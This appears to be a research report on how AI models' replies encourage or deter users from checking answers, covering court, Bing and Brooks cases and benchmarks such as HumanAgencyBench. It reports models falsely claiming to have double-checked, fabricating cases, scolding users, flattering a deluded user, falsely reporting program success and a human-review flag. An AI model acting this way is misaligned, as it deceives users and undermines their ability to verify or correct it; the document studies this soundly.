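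Reassurance alone is weak evidence because an assistant may give it whether or not its answer is right. Suppose that, when asked to double-check, an assistant says "Yes" to 95% of its right dates and 90% of its wrong ones. That "Yes" should lower the user's estimate of the chance of error only from 10% to 9.5%. Checking the city's website is still worth about $15 and costs $5, but a user who treats the "Yes" as a fresh check and lowers the estimate to 2% will skip it.

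A short "Yes" is still the best reply when the assistant has good grounds for its answer, as with the well-known hash of "hello".

### *Mata v. Avianca*

In 2023, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court decision it had described was real, and ChatGPT said it was, although the decision did not exist. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the federal judge's ruling on the lawyers' conduct, describes what happened.

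The lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was working for Roberto Mata, who had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late, so Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases to counter this. It made up several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, filed the document citing them on March 1, 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases.

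Schwartz eventually gave the court screenshots of his questions. When he asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT said yes. According to the part of the exchange reproduced by Mondaq, he then asked for its source. ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and said that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case did exist and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, Willison (2023) objected that ChatGPT could not double-check anything. In his view, people often answer "Are you sure?" with "Yes, I double-checked", and the model had learned to continue a conversation in the usual way.

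The court record doesn't establish that this reply led Schwartz to file the fake cases. His affidavit of May 25 implied that ChatGPT had reassured him before he relied on it. In a declaration on June 6, he said that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions in May, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

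Schwartz also made a better check by looking for the full text of *Varghese* himself. He couldn't find it, which was a sign that the case was fake, but he told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access because he did not believe ChatGPT could invent a case.

When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. An assistant asked for its source can therefore invent the document as well as the reference. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not authentic, and its docket number belonged to another case. Judge Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty.

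### Bing and the year 2022

An assistant can also encourage a user to dismiss contrary evidence, as Schwartz did. In February 2023, someone asked the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine when *Avatar: The Way of Water*, released the previous December, was showing in Blackpool, England. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes screenshots of the exchange that circulated online. Bing replied that the film was not out yet and explained, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022.

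The user's phone showed 2023, but Bing suggested that the phone was malfunctioning or that the user had accidentally changed its date. It told the user, "You are wasting my time and yours," and recommended that they apologize or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Fast Company Middle East also quotes Bing as claiming to have "many reliable sources of information" and adding, "Please don't doubt me."

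In the model of checking, blaming the phone lowers q, because a faulty phone wouldn't help the user find an error. The scolding raises c by making it unpleasant to ask again. There is no sign that either worked here, since anyone can look up the year in several places. Both might work better on someone asking about a tax rule or a drug dose, where the evidence is harder to judge.

The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) reports that Bing gave the correct date when users asked for it directly. Bing may have kept to the wrong year because that year fitted its earlier claim about the film. If so, asking a plain question in a new conversation would have been a better check than continuing to argue. Microsoft told Pringle's magazine, *Fortune*, that it expected mistakes during the preview. Soon afterwards, it restricted how much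 people could interact with the chatbot.

### More than 50 reality checks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, got friendlier replies than the Bing user and took much longer to reject them. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his son showed him a video about it. He spent 300 hours talking with it over the next three weeks and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet.

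DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated *New York Times* investigation, draws on the full transcript of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, which runs to more than 3,000 pages. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. When he asked on the first night whether he sounded delusional, it told him he was "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT said this gave him a "unique perspective", as he recalls in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

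Brooks looked for evidence beyond reassurance, but most of it reached him through ChatGPT. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT began writing real programs to attack encryption. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT falsely reported that they had succeeded, and Brooks lacked the expertise to notice. He wrote to security specialists and government agencies, and almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him that they were silent because his findings were so serious. A friend he confided in was also excited, and so did little to challenge him.

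Brooks finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it told him the discovery was not real. According to Michigan Public, the lack of replies from experts had already weakened his belief, so Gemini's answer may not be the only reason he changed his mind.

Brooks's question to Gemini had presented the whole story at once, without weeks of encouragement before it. When the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of the original conversation, both continued much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they took over. Each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages. This small, informal test suggests that describing the situation afresh matters at least as much as switching to another company's model.

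*An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports an analysis by Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. After Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Adler found the claims convincing enough to ask OpenAI whether the company had added the feature, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. A user without his contacts would have had no easy way to find this out.

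Brooks's experience is an extreme case that became news, so it doesn't show how often reassurance has such effects. He has since sued OpenAI. The company told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had improved how the product responds to people in distress.

Later models vary. 404 Media describes a study from April 2026 in which researchers in New York and London tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion. According to Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety*, the newest GPT model and Claude were the safest, and Grok and Gemini did worst. The safer models became more cautious as the conversations went on, so an assistant's judgement doesn't have to get worse over a long conversation. Because the user was simulated, the study can't show whether a more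 cautious reply would have changed Brooks's mind.

### Asking whether a false claim is true

A user may want to check a claim that came from somewhere else, such as a friend or a textbook. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares a direct request to verify such a claim with requests that merely mention it. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into 2,685 false statements and 895 true ones, spread equally over English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They put these to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three ways:

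- a user asked, "Is the following statement true?"
- a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or resources related to the statement
- a professor asked for academic papers related to it.

The direct question served as the benchmark for what a model could recognise as false. Most models disputed fewer false statements when the user asked for resources or papers instead, though the gap was small for the two Qwen models. Across those indirect requests, 65.3% of replies contained some pushback. In roughly a third of cases, then, the user received help researching a false claim with no phrase to indicate that anything was wrong. (The researchers did not count technical details that contradicted the claim, because an ordinary reader might miss them.)

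Much of the pushback was also hard to recognise. Overall, 29.4% of replies to indirect requests mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, as did 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most models tended to put the agreeable part first. A reply might call a claim insightful and only later mention that it is "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification".

The researchers then tested how 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese interpreted such replies. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply to the student. Some saw replies that openly called the statement wrong, while others saw indirect pushback, praise followed by indirect pushback, or only affirmation.

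English speakers correctly rated the statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback. The figures for German speakers were 43.8% and 28.6%. In both languages, only explicit refutation reliably moved people's beliefs in the right direction. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that combined affirmation with indirect pushback did so, which the researchers had not expected. Each group had about 25 people per language, so this difference may not hold up in a larger study.

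The participants' task was to pick good search terms, so they had little reason to look for a correction. The average reply to an indirect request was about 47 lines long, and two or three of those lines contained pushback. People who had asked "Is this true?" would presumably have read with that question in mind and might have noticed more.

These results favour asking directly, but that doesn't always work. Each statement in the human study was one that at least one model had failed to dispute when asked directly. The experiment tested claims that users brought to the assistant, and a model may be less likely to reject a claim it has just made itself.

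### Giving up right answers

Asking an assistant "Are you sure?" doesn't help a user if the assistant always keeps its answer or always changes it. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models classification questions and then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average. Every model was less accurate after the challenge, by 17% on average.

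Suppose an assistant gives 100 permit dates, of which 90 are right. When users ask if it is sure, it abandons 20% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It is twice as likely to drop a wrong answer as a right one, so a change is some evidence that the original answer was wrong. But it gives up 18 right dates and only 4 wrong ones, which leaves at most 76 right. When this assistant changes its answer, the original date was right 82% of the time.

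A user who knows this can still learn from the change, because two different dates from the same assistant are a good reason to open the city's website. But the apology can mislead users by making it look as if the assistant checked the second date.

The ten models in that experiment are now long out of date, so the percentages don't apply to today's assistants, but the underlying trade-off remains. *Pushback in a Haystack* tried starting models' replies with the words "Wait a minute", which led them to dispute false statements more often. For some models in English, this closed the gap with the direct question. But some of the gains came with more disputes of true statements. This is only loosely comparable to a user's challenge, because the words were in the model's own reply, but in both cases a general prompt to doubt can make a model doubt what is correct.

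Users need an assistant that responds to evidence. If the user says "The notice on the door says Monday", the assistant has a reason to reconsider. Bing dismissed this kind of evidence when it rejected the date on the user's phone. If the user says only "Hmm, really?", the assistant has a reason to check again, but not yet to change the date.

### Why the same assistant is a weak check

Asking the same assistant twice provides little independent confirmation. If it learned last year's deadline in training, it is likely to give that date again. It also tends to stay consistent with its earlier answer, which is still part of the conversation.

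A separate source, such as a clerk who confirms 90% of right dates and 10% of wrong ones, is a better check than asking the assistant again. If the clerk agrees that the deadline is Friday, the chance of error falls from 10% to about 1.2%, and a visit to the website is worth less than $2. When the assistant merely stands by its own answer, as in the earlier example, the chance of error is still 9.5%, and the website is still worth visiting.

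Repeating the question can make a user more certain of something false if they count each reply as new evidence. One such reassurance should barely change the user's mind, but a user who treated 50 of them as independent would lower their estimate of the chance of error from 10% to about 0.7%, even though they learned nothing new after the first. It isn't clear from Brooks's case how he weighed each reply.

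When a user asks again in a new conversation, the model can't see its earlier answer, but its training is the same. A model from a different company has less in common with the first, but the two can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore better evidence than agreement between two replies from one chatbot, but weaker than it would be if the chatbots' errors were independent.

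The reply also depends on how the user asks. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that models were less likely to dispute a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend. It also cites several studies in which models became more sycophantic when users sounded more certain or claimed more authority. A user checking a deadline may therefore get different answers to "So it's definitely Friday, right?" and "That can't be right, can it?", and either answer may just repeat the user's own opinion. Training that rewards replies people like may be part of the cause.

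### When a recheck is real evidence

Thinking again without new information can help only when reasoning can test the answer. A model may catch an arithmetic mistake on a second pass, but it can't work out that a city has moved its deadline. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models at the time struggled to correct even their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying.

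A search or a program can give the assistant evidence that the model lacks, but only if the result could have shown the answer to be wrong. If the assistant has said that a permit is due on Friday, it can test that answer by opening the city's current permit page, which might say Monday. Searching for "permit deadline Friday" and citing the first page that agrees would not test it. Similarly, if the assistant misunderstands a loan formula, a calculator that uses the wrong formula will pass a test the assistant bases on the same misunderstanding. A better test compares the calculator's result with a worked example from the bank.

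The assistant also has to run the check and report it accurately. The mathematician Terence Tao, who reviewed Brooks's formulas for the *Times*, said in 2025 that models asked to verify something with code will often "just cheat". Newer agents appear to make fewer false reports, but they still make some. An assistant that does run a search can also draw the wrong conclusion from it. Bing stated the correct date and the film's release date in a single sentence, then got wrong which came first.

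A good recheck therefore leaves something for the user to inspect, such as the page and the line with the date, or the test and its output. This also makes the user's own check cheaper. In the permit example, spending $5 to confirm the assistant's report was worthwhile only if the user thought more than about 31% of such reports were false. If a link to the right line cuts that cost to 50 cents, the threshold falls to about 3%.

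## Measuring whether an assistant invites or deters checking

Researchers can measure an assistant's effect on checking at three levels: what the assistant writes, what users do, and whether users catch errors. In the permit example, they could record whether the assistant links to the city's page, whether the user opens the link, and whether the user notices that the page lists Monday, not Friday. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next, since a user may ignore the link, or open it and misread the date.

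The text of an assistant's replies is the easiest thing to measure, because a program can score thousands of them without involving any users. The most important thing to measure is whether users catch errors, but this takes participants, time and answers that the researchers know to be wrong.

### Scoring what an assistant writes

A test of an assistant's wording needs pairs of similar questions where the assistant gets one right and the other wrong. For example, an assistant with no tools might give the correct MD5 hash for "hello" but not for "gremlin". A user can't tell from the questions which answer is doubtful, so any useful warning has to come from the reply.

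Suppose an assistant warns users to check something specific in 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. The difference, 45 percentage points, measures how well its warnings distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The difference is zero for an assistant that warns users about every answer or about none.

Sometimes an assistant has no indication that its answer is wrong. If it learned last year's permit dates for two cities and only one city has since changed its date, nothing it learned shows which answer is out of date. It should point users to each city's permit page. A fair test includes some questions of this kind and scores them separately.

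Testers also need to ask a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?", because some behaviour that deters checking appears only when a user expresses doubt. They can then score the whole exchange with a rubric, a list of acts to look for.

| What to look at | Deters checking | Invites checking |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Sounds certain without grounds | Names the part that may be wrong |
| Support | Mentions an unnamed authority | Links to a page that supports the claim |
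| Reports of checking | Reports a check that never happened | Shows the page or the test output |
| Reply to "Are you sure?" | Repeats the answer or blames the user | Checks again, or says that it can't |
| Other sources | Says that asking anyone else is pointless | Says who or what could settle the question |

Counting deterring and inviting acts separately is better than subtracting one from the other. A reply might link to a permit page and falsely add, "I've already checked it, so you needn't look." If the link cancelled out the false claim, the reply would score as neutral, although the user now has little reason to open the link. Biswas and Lin warn against a similar mistake, giving as much credit for mentioning an authority as for providing a source the user can open. That would let an assistant improve its score by mentioning experts more often.

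Examples help scorers apply a rubric consistently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI can disempower users, includes short cases in its codebook. In one, a user asks about a viral post claiming that coffee causes cancer. The AI explains that one would need to see the study, describes the scientific consensus and recommends authoritative sources. The codebook contrasts replies like this with sycophantic ones that let questionable claims pass.

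### Using a model as the judge

An AI model can apply the rubric to far more replies than people could read. The model needs the correct answer, or confident wording may mislead it just as it may mislead a user. It also needs a log of the tools the assistant used, because an assistant can write "I checked the city's website" without having opened the page.

Even a fairly accurate judge can misestimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies contain a false report of checking. If the judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies, it flags 67 replies, of which only 18 contain a false report. A person would have to read the flagged replies before anyone quoted a rate.

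To validate the judge against people, researchers would test whether people who read a reply agree with the judge about which acts it contains. They would also test whether replies the judge scores as deterring make people check less, by giving people the same answers in different wording and recording whether they check them. An act that made no difference to checking would not belong in the score, however objectionable it sounded.

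*Pushback in a Haystack* comes close to this approach by testing models' replies on readers. Indirect pushback mostly failed to change the readers' beliefs, so a text score that gave it full credit would have been too high. The researchers measured beliefs but not whether readers looked anything up.

### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest existing test. It measures whether assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. The study tested 25 models on six behaviours. Five are somewhat relevant to checking, but only the correction of misinformation is directly about errors.

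| Behaviour | Average score | Bearing on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct misinformation | 39.6% | The assistant points out a mistake in what the user wrote |
| Encourage learning | 33.5% | The user may become better able to judge later answers |
| Ask clarifying questions | 24.2% | A question may reveal that the user has the wrong permit in mind |
| Defer important decisions | 39.2% | The user keeps a reason to look for other advice |
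| Maintain social boundaries | 33.0% | Doubt may feel less rude if there is no supposed friendship |
| Avoid value manipulation | 42.1% | None |

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups by similarity and chose one from each. This gave them varied tests that they didn't have to write by hand.

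OpenAI's o3 then judged the replies, starting each at ten points and deducting points for listed faults. In one test of encouraging learning, a statistics student asked for help understanding a regression result without being told the answer. A model that asked guiding questions kept all ten points. Another explained the result outright, asked no questions and suggested no further study. Its deductions totaled 18 points, so it received the minimum score of zero.

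Measuring deterrence would require a test similar to the one for misinformation. In that test, each user message was a dense paragraph with one false statement, and the judge saw that statement alongside the assistant's reply. The user did not ask for a correction, so the test measured whether the assistant volunteered one. But the mistake was always the user's. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test how assistants present their own wrong answers, whether they falsely claim to have checked them, or how they respond to "Are you sure?"

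The results also show that such scores can be sensitive to how a question is asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked clarifying questions unusually often for its time, but its score fell after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit. In early trials, models' multiple-choice answers were inconsistent with their open-ended replies. A test of whether an assistant deters checking should therefore score ordinary replies and try several wordings of each question.

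To compare the judge, o3, with people, the researchers had 468 online workers assess 900 replies. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while a typical worker's agreement with the average of the other workers was 0.32. Other AI judges agreed with o3 more closely, but AI judges may share blind spots. The workers' low agreement suggests that a rubric for deterrence should describe acts that people can recognise easily, such as giving a link.

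### Newer tests

No published test appears to score deterrence of checking directly. The closest recent one, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), is much broader. It combines measures from 26 benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench, into 809 criteria. Some cover calibration, sycophancy and hallucination, and others cover whether the assistant gives users the context and resources to evaluate something for themselves. On the latter, models showed the desirable behaviours in 47.1% of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in only 25.6%.

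One AI model plays the user for up to six messages, and another judges whether the assistant showed a given behaviour. Across 48,540 conversations with ten models, assistants showed desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided harmful ones 53.1% of the time. For physical health, the figures were 72.9% and 34.9%. Assistants that often gave useful health information also often overstepped, for example by offering a diagnosis, which supports scoring desirable and harmful behaviours separately.

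Longer conversations can reveal behaviour that a single reply would not. In one conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra first helped a user weigh a job offer, but when the user demanded a definite answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." When the user objected, it admitted it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs. A judge who saw only the first or last reply would have missed the overconfident answer.

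The simulated users pursued planned objectives at set points in the conversation, such as challenging the assistant's previous reply. This planning made repeated conversations more consistent in which objectives came up, reducing disagreement from 18.9% to 6.1%. A test of deterrence could use the same method to ask every assistant "Are you sure?" after both right and wrong answers.

The resulting rates don't measure how often assistants misbehave in ordinary use, because reviewers rated 70.9% of a sample of the conversations as putting significant or extreme pressure on the assistant. The judge is also imperfect. Its decision matched the majority view of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, and when it assessed the same 240 cases three times, it reached the same decision all three times in 82.5% of them.

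### What users do in the chat

Biswas and Lin looked for signs of checking in 489,283 pairs, each made up of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from 98,007 conversations in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to have recorded. The analysis covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity.

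A pair qualified if the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. An AI model sorted the 368,644 qualifying pairs by whether the user checked the answer (such as "What is your source?"), challenged it (such as "The notice says Monday"), or accepted it, which meant continuing without doing either. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of qualifying pairs, which the researchers call the scrutiny rate. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

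Answers mentioned research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of qualifying pairs but contained a web link in 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The true ratio is probably lower, because a reviewer checked a small sample of the phrases counted as mentions of authority and judged only about two-thirds to be real ones. Correcting for this gives about 16 to 1. Answers that mentioned an outside authority were hardly more likely than others to include a link.

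Some links may also have been lost when people exported the conversations. In Perplexity's records, 39.8% of the answers that seemed to cite something had no saved source, but the original screen may have shown one.

The researchers then compared users' reactions to answers with and without particular features. They adjusted for the conversation's opening topic, the model, and the answer's length and position in the conversation. In the table, a ratio of 1.23 for checking means that if users made 100 checks for every 1,000 acceptances without the feature, they made 123 with it.

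| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Strong confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Mentions outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggests verifying | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refuses part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Includes a web link | 1.73 | 1.86 |

(The figures for links come from a model with a less detailed adjustment for the system used, because links were so rare.)

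Users checked and challenged answers slightly more when the assistant suggested verifying them. Expressed uncertainty had a smaller association with both, but it was the only feature linked significantly more to checking than to challenging. This difference was larger in technical help conversations, where users checked uncertain answers a little more and challenged them less. For example, someone fixing a computer who is told "It may be the driver" can easily ask how to find out.

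These figures give little support to the idea that confident or authoritative wording deters checking. Strong confidence had no clear association with checking (0.96, with an uncertainty range of 0.84 to 1.11), and users scrutinized answers more when assistants mentioned authority. However, assistants may mention research more often when a subject is disputed, and users may already ask more questions about such subjects. Adjusting for broad topics such as "seeking information" would not remove that difference, so the figures neither confirm nor rule out a deterrent effect.

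Wording also poorly predicted what users did next. A model given only the answer's features did little better than chance at predicting whether users would accept, check or challenge the answer. A model given only the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation did somewhat better, though still poorly.

Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, users questioned or disputed at least 70.6% of answers. Conversations about technical help were more likely to be in this group than those about writing (14.0% against 5.2%). Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to scrutinise an answer if they had scrutinised the previous one, but this was mostly because some conversations involved more scrutiny throughout. Within individual conversations of at least five qualifying pairs,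 the link between scrutinising one answer and scrutinising the next was close to zero, though it was slightly positive in longer conversations. Questioning one answer therefore doesn't seem to make users much more likely to question the next.

### What chat logs miss

The scrutiny rate leaves out checks made outside the chat unless the user mentions them. If the permit user opens the city's page, sees the same date the assistant gave and writes "Thanks, now help me with the form", the exchange is logged as an acceptance. If the page gives a different date, the user may write "The website says Monday", which counts as a challenge. Outside checks are therefore more likely to appear in the log when they find an error.

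This makes it risky to compare assistants by their scrutiny rates. Suppose users of two assistants check half of all answers, catch 80% of the errors in the answers they check, and challenge every error they catch. If one assistant is wrong 10% of the time and the other 2%, users will challenge 4% of the first assistant's answers and 0.8% of the second's. In the log, users of the more accurate assistant will look five times less careful, although both groups check equally often.

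Biswas and Lin also had to exclude answers that received no reply. The data therefore leave out cases where a user left to check the answer or acted on it at once. This exclusion matters especially for Perplexity, where the typical conversation in the sample had only one answer with a reply.

The labels contain errors too. A single human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's checking labels, 92% of its challenging labels and 81% of its accepting labels. The review did not estimate how many checks the model had missed.

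Users report more checking than the logs show. In Pyae's survey, 68.0% of respondents said they always verified factual content, 51.6% numbers and 47.7% output for work. The logs may show only 28.7% because people do most of their checking elsewhere, but respondents may also overstate how careful they are. A browser extension like the one in *The Decision to Verify* can record the pages people open, but not what they learn from them.

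### Clicks and copying

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how 77 people handled text from an assistant based on GPT-4 during three kinds of task. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

The researchers had instructed the assistant to make mistakes and defend them. It gave a faulty ranking of 15 items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, introduced 11 errors into a summary of a scientific article, and made 20 false statements about a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of these errors left in participants' final work. For the ranking, they measured it as how much worse participants did with the assistant than without it.

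The researchers cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and had software group similar ones. They then looked for groups whose segments came mostly from people with high or low overreliance, and described five patterns.

| Behaviour | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Five or six copies or pastes a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes with edits |
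| Starting the task (summary, trip) | No distinct pattern | Reading the task before turning to the assistant |
| Consulting the assistant (ranking) | Returning to its reply for each item | Reading its reply, then ranking the items independently |
| Editing (summary) | Moving quickly to a large block of text, then copying or pasting it | Changing particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Pausing, then asking the assistant a follow-up question | No distinct pattern |

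Counting every question as a successful check can be misleading, as the hesitation pattern shows. Some participants noticed a problem, asked about it and then accepted the assistant's explanation. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the assistant "and it convinced me". In a chat log, this exchange would count as scrutiny, even though the error was not corrected.

Copying is an indirect sign of overreliance. Pasting a whole paragraph is efficient if the paragraph is right, and the user may already have checked it. Liu and colleagues gave each person one overreliance score per task and applied it to every segment of the recording, so they could not link individual pastes to specific errors. They also gave participants 15 minutes for each task and told them to use the assistant, which would have encouraged copying. They say they don't have enough data to predict overreliance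 from these patterns.

### Measuring reliance

Earlier studies of AI advice often measured reliance by how often people agreed with the AI. That measure also counts people who had already reached the same answer on their own. Some researchers instead record how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For numerical answers, they can measure how far people move toward the AI's answer. If a user guesses that a permit costs $100, the assistant says $200 and the user settles on $150, the user has moved halfway.

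Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such measures don't suit conversations with language models. Users may ask the assistant before forming a view, adopt only part of a reply, or change their minds gradually over several messages. The researchers suggest measuring how much of the assistant's text survives in the user's final work and comparing how often people rely on answers with how often the answers are right. They also recommend tracking users' checks and planting errors in the assistant's answers during controlled studies.

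Agreement alone is also a poor measure of judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can do well with an accurate system just by complying with it. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time, but will catch none of the errors.

A measure that counts only accepted errors has the opposite weakness, because people can improve their score by rejecting every answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of evidence on scepticism, verification and reliance, describes an experiment that tested three ways of reducing overreliance. All three reduced it in at least some settings, but they generally failed to make people's reliance more appropriate. Some participants became more confident after making poor decisions about when to rely on the AI.

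### Whether users catch errors

The number of checks is a poor measure of success. Suppose two assistants each give 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and checking a wrong answer reveals the error 80% of the time.

Users of assistant A check 30% of its 1,000 answers, whether right or wrong. Of these 300 checks, 30 are of wrong answers, and they catch 24 errors. Users of assistant B check 70% of its 100 wrong answers and 20% of its 900 right ones. They make 70 + 180 = 250 checks and catch 56 errors. B's users check less and catch more than twice as many errors because B's replies make it easier to tell which answers need checking.

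The next table adds two extreme strategies. It assumes a check costs $5, as in the permit example, and a missed error costs $50 or $200.

| | Checks | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost at $50 an error | Total cost at $200 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Users of A | 300 | 24 | 76 | $5,300 | $16,700 |
| Users of B | 250 | 56 | 44 | $3,450 | $10,050 |
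| Check everything | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | $6,000 | $9,000 |

If each error costs $50, A's users would do better not to check at all, while B's users do best of the four. If each error costs $200, checking everything is cheapest. Even the answers that B's users leave unchecked are wrong 4% of the time, so checking one of them would save $6.40 on average and cost $5. Checking the answers most likely to be wrong is valuable at both levels, but how much users should check depends on the cost of an error.

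Users also have to act on what they find. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with an AI system that rates teaching videos, planting wrong ratings among the right ones and asking experts how far they agreed with each. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They disagreed more often when the error was larger, with 55% of ratings that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

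With a 10% error rate, as in the worked example, people who performed like these experts would catch 44 errors but also object to 90 right answers. Most of their objections would be mistaken, even though the false-alarm rate sounds low. A mistaken objection takes only a little time if it leads people to recheck the source, but if they simply discard the answer, they lose a correct one.

The experts seldom changed their own ratings, doing so 21% of the time after seeing a wrong AI rating and 17% after seeing a right one. *EduPanel* concludes that they often recognised a faulty rating without changing their own. An outcome measure should therefore record whether a person checked, whether they recognised the error, and what they did about it.

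### What a good score must reward

An assistant should score higher when its users check more of its wrong answers than its right ones, find the errors and correct them. It should lose points for the time and effort users spend checking and for any right answers they reject. The score should also weight errors by the harm they do, so that catching a wrong permit date counts for more than catching a spelling mistake.

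One way to combine these is to calculate what share of the possible saving users achieve. In the worked example, with errors costing $50, checking nothing costs $5,000. Someone who somehow checked only the 100 wrong answers would pay $500 for checks and lose $1,000 to errors the checks missed, a total of $1,500, so the largest possible saving is $3,500. B's users save $1,550, or 44% of it, while A's users lose $300 more than if they had checked nothing.

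The total loss has to appear next to this score, because the score ignores how often the assistant is wrong. If a third assistant, C, makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers and nobody checks them, its users achieve none of the possible saving. But they lose only $1,000, compared with $3,450 for B's users. If the score appeared alone, developers could seem to do better by making an assistant whose frequent mistakes are easy to spot.

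A text score helps find problems quickly, but it should count as evidence about checking only if it predicts these outcomes. Sturgeon and colleagues call their own test a diagnostic tool and advise against trying to maximise its scores. This caution applies even more to a rubric for deterrence, because an assistant could score well by adding links and caveats that don't help anyone find an error.

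### Other explanations for a difference

If users of two assistants check at different rates, the assistants' wording may not be the reason.

| Confound | How it can mislead | How to allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Users have fewer errors to challenge | Use the same answers for both assistants |
| Difficulty and stakes | Hard or important questions attract both caveats and checks | Use the same questions, with known costs for errors |
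| Users' habits and knowledge | Careful people may choose one assistant over another | Assign people at random |
| Ease of checking | A link or button saves time whatever the wording | Vary the tools and the wording separately |
| Length and format | A long reply may hide a warning or seem more thorough | Keep the length and layout similar |
| Checks elsewhere | Users appear to accept answers that they looked up | Record page visits and ask what users found |
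| Study conditions | Deadlines, or a warning about planted errors, change how people behave | Compare the results with ordinary use |

Random assignment deals with differences between users, but researchers must still decide how many errors to include. If half of the answers are wrong, participants may soon become suspicious and check more than they would at home. If only 2% are wrong, 1,000 answers contain just 20 errors. If users checked 30% of those errors, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect most effects of wording. Researchers can keep errors rare by giving each person only one or two wrong answers among many right ones, but they then need a lot of participants.

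## Which prompts, sources and warnings get people to check

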